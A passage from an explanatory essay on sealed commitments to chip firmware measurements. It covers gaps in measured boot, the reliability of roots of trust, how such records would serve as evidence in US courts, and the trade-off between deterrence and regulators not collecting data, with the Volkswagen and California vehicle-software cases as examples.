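Opening a commitment doesn't reveal changes that an attacker makes after start-up, a gap in measured boot that Sadeghi and Stüble identified. An attacker could make such changes by exploiting a bug or, as Chen and colleagues pointed out, by altering memory that the system had temporarily written to disk. In the running example, an operator could load approved release C, exploit a bug in it and zero the counter directly, and all the commitments would still open to release C.

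More frequent measurement reduces this gap. On servers, the Linux operating system can hash files as programs use them and add each hash to a protected register. The verifier then checks the log of hashes against a policy, which might reject library versions with known flaws. A chip could do the same whenever it loaded another component, and its root of trust could rehash the firmware in memory at random times. Hashing files doesn't detect changes to a program that is already running, and neither method can check the counter, because it has no fixed correct value to compare with a reference. The designer has to make the counter hard to change instead, perhaps with a hardware register that can only go up.

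A commitment also can't correct a false measurement, so it is only as reliable as the root of trust that made it. Even if the chipmaker is honest, an operator that physically defeated its chips' protection could produce validly signed reports of firmware the chips never loaded.

This matters for old records because people find flaws in roots of trust years after chips go on sale. For audit certificates, Imamura says the manufacturer normally updates the affected components and revokes the old version. Certificates from that version then stop passing verification, and the issuer repeats the computation on a repaired machine. But a chip can't repeat a past start-up, so the arbiter would have to decide whether an attacker could plausibly have exploited the flaw by the time of that start-up. A record that the regulator logged years before anyone could have done so would deserve more weight than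 one from the week before the repair.

A false report is less likely if the operator's traffic records, electricity bills and delivery records match the opened measurements. If they don't match, the commitment at least prevents the operator from changing the measurements to remove the contradiction.

### Proof in court

A regulator that wants to fine the operator has to show that chip 4,663 ran release B, that release B allows a reset, and that somebody used the reset. An opened commitment is evidence only for the first claim. The analysis of the archived firmware supports the second. For the third, the regulator needs other evidence, such as traffic records that show far more work than the counter registered.

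Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records, or that a copy of some data is identical to the original. Experts commonly compare hashes to show that a copy is identical. An arbiter could certify that the opened measurement and the salt reproduce the commitment in the regulator's log. This would only authenticate the record, and the operator may still argue that the chip measured wrongly.

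The operator can also challenge the certifier. American courts generally don't apply the hearsay rule, which limits the use of out-of-court statements as evidence, to output a machine produces by itself. But a property certificate records a human judgement that release B had a working counter. A judge may want the examiner to testify, and the operator's lawyers will ask what the examiner tested.

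Operators will also ask for the firmware. In 2008, the Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted readings from a breath-alcohol tester, with conditions on their use, after outside experts had examined its source code. If the regulator can't give the operator's expert the image of release B because the manufacturer treats it as secret, the court may give the opened hash little weight. Manufacturers should therefore agree in advance to show archived firmware to experts bound by confidentiality.

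With property reports alone, the regulator could prove which properties each chip reported on each day. That evidence would suit a case against the certifier, whose mistake made the reports false, better than one against the operator. With exact measurements on file, the regulator wouldn't have to explain salts and trustees, although both sides would still need firmware experts. The advantage of a sealed record over a plain one is that the operator can't easily accuse the regulator of choosing the case after browsing the company's firmware history, because the regulator couldn't read the record before it was opened.

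### Deterrence, and an excuse not to collect data

The best argument for commitments is that they lock in the evidence before anyone has a reason to change it. An operator that loads forbidden firmware in March leaves a record it can't rewrite in September, and it doesn't know in March whether a flaw, a tip or a random draw will lead an arbiter to that record. An honest operator benefits too, because if it's accused of running release B, it can open its records to show that it ran release C.

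The Volkswagen case makes the deterrent look weaker. Volkswagen offered official firmware to repair shops on its website, including images with the defeat device, so outsiders could obtain strong evidence of the fraud. The company still refined the device in late 2014, when California was already investigating. Stored evidence deters cheating only if somebody is likely to examine it. Operators will take sealed records much more seriously if the regulator employs people who open some every week and can analyse the firmware they find than if it just files the commitments and waits.

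The best argument against commitments is that they may give regulators an excuse not to collect data they need. An agency with sealed records can tell its critics that the information is available on demand. But it needs grounds to demand it, and it often finds grounds by looking through data. After a few years without that data, it may have no staff who know what an ordinary firmware history looks like.

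California's experience supports this worry. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *On Board Diagnostic System Vehicle Tampering Prevention* (2019) described referees using the identifiers when modifications were likely, for example after an engine change or a police citation. This resembles opening a commitment on suspicion. In 2021, the state began to fail any car with unapproved software. It could prepare for that because it had gathered the identifiers from inspected cars since 2015, according to *California Smog Inspectors to Check for Illegally Tuned Vehicles* in SEMA News, which is published by a trade association for car-parts makers. If the identifiers had been sealed, the state could not have used them to prepare.

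Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is often a property report with no sealed commitment to the exact measurements. This is persuasive when operators write their own firmware or when a foreign government oversees them, because a demand for every exact hash would probably end either arrangement. It is less persuasive for a national regulator whose operators install a manufacturer's public releases. That regulator could probably require the hashes by law, as California does for cars, and would give up a useful tool by accepting commitments instead.

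Sealed records could also open automatically after a fixed time. If the trustees released the opening values two years after each report, most of the firmware would be out of date by then and less useful to an attacker or competitor. The regulator could search complete histories without asking permission, though only after the delay, and its analysts would stay in practice. The law would have to choose between this and letting the trustees destroy old keys unused, which would limit the damage from a theft.
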